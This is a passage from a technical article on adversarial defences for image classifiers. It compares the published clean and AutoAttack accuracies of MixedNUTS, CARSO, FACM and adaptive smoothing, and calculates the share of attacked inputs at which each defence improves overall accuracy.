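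| Dataset | Robust network, clean → AutoAttack | MixedNUTS, clean → AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% → 71.07% | 95.19% → 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% → 42.67% | 83.08% → 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% → 59.56% | 81.48% → 58.50% |

Bai, Zhou and colleagues attacked MixedNUTS with a version of AutoAttack that they strengthened for this defence. The attack had to work around the accurate network's lack of a useful gradient, which results from giving one class a probability of exactly 1.

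The guarantee also provides a check on the measured robustness. If the mixture keeps 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack, its accuracy should be about 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and 42.0% on CIFAR-100. The measured accuracies are 69.71% and 41.80%. The robust network's margins therefore account for almost all of the measured robustness, so gradient masking could have inflated it only slightly.

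On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing mix the same two networks, but MixedNUTS's accuracy is 2.13 points lower on clean images and 3.08 points higher under AutoAttack. Most of the benefit of mixing therefore doesn't depend on hidden-layer activations. The two methods can be combined. MixedNUTS seems to be the most recent version of this approach.

### When does a defence pay?

Suppose a share s of all inputs are attacked. If a system's clean accuracy is C and its accuracy under attack is R, its overall accuracy is

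(1 − s) · C + s · R

Now suppose a defence lowers C by c points and raises R by r points. It improves overall accuracy if s · r is greater than (1 − s) · c, which means that s must be greater than

c / (c + r)

This is the break-even share. Here it is for several defences, using their published scores:

| Defence | Compared with | Attack | Clean points lost | Points gained under attack | Break-even share |
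|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARSO, CIFAR-10 | Its classifier alone | AutoAttack | 5.30 | 8.40 | 39% |
| CARSO, CIFAR-100 | Its classifier alone | AutoAttack | 5.79 | 27.47 | 17% |
| FACM, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classifier | White-box PGD | 2.50 | 0.61 | 80% |
| FACM, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classifier | NATTACK | 2.50 | 78.50 | 3% |
| Fast-FACM, CIFAR-10 | TRADES classifier | AutoAttack | 1.56 | −0.10 | Never pays |
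| Robust network, CIFAR-100 | Accurate network | AutoAttack | 16.16 | 42.67 | 27% |
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-100 | Accurate network | AutoAttack | 6.17 | 38.72 | 14% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | Accurate network | AutoAttack | 8.30 | 41.80 | 17% |

For FACM on the ordinary classifier, the 3% share applies only if attackers can't get gradients and have to rely on query-only attacks.

The result for CARSO depends heavily on whether its reported robust accuracy is correct. If a better attack lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.13% to 70%, the break-even share would rise from 39% to 70%. Below 67.73%, the robust accuracy of its classifier alone, CARSO would be worse than that classifier at any share of adversarial inputs. A drop in CARSO's robust accuracy is a serious possibility because its combining rule probably masks gradients.

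The best of the four CIFAR-100 systems built from the same two networks depends on the share of inputs that are attacked. By our calculation, the accurate network alone is best below 14%, adaptive smoothing between 14% and 41%, MixedNUTS between 41% and 90%, and the robust network alone above 90%. Mixing the two networks therefore helps over a wide range of attack rates, but not when attacks are rare.

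The calculation treats the share of attacked inputs as fixed, but attackers may try more often once they learn that a system is easy to fool. They can also concentrate on the images that matter most to them and, against a randomised defence, submit the same image repeatedly. The calculation also leaves out how much computation each defence needs. CARSO runs its classifier nine times per image, while MixedNUTS can add as little as 25% to the computation of a robust network.

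The largest omission is that mistakes don't all cost the same. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly meet ordinary street signs and rarely an adversarial one, but a successful attack on a sign could be far more harmful than a typical mistake. If a mistake under attack costs k times as much as a mistake on a clean image, the break-even share becomes

c / (c + k · r)

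With k = 10, the share of inputs that must be attacked for CARSO to be worth using on CIFAR-10 falls from 39% to about 6%. If only one input in a thousand is attacked, k would have to be about 630, even if CARSO's published scores are right. At the same attack rate on CIFAR-100, k would have to be about 200 for MixedNUTS and 160 for adaptive smoothing to be worth using over the accurate network alone.
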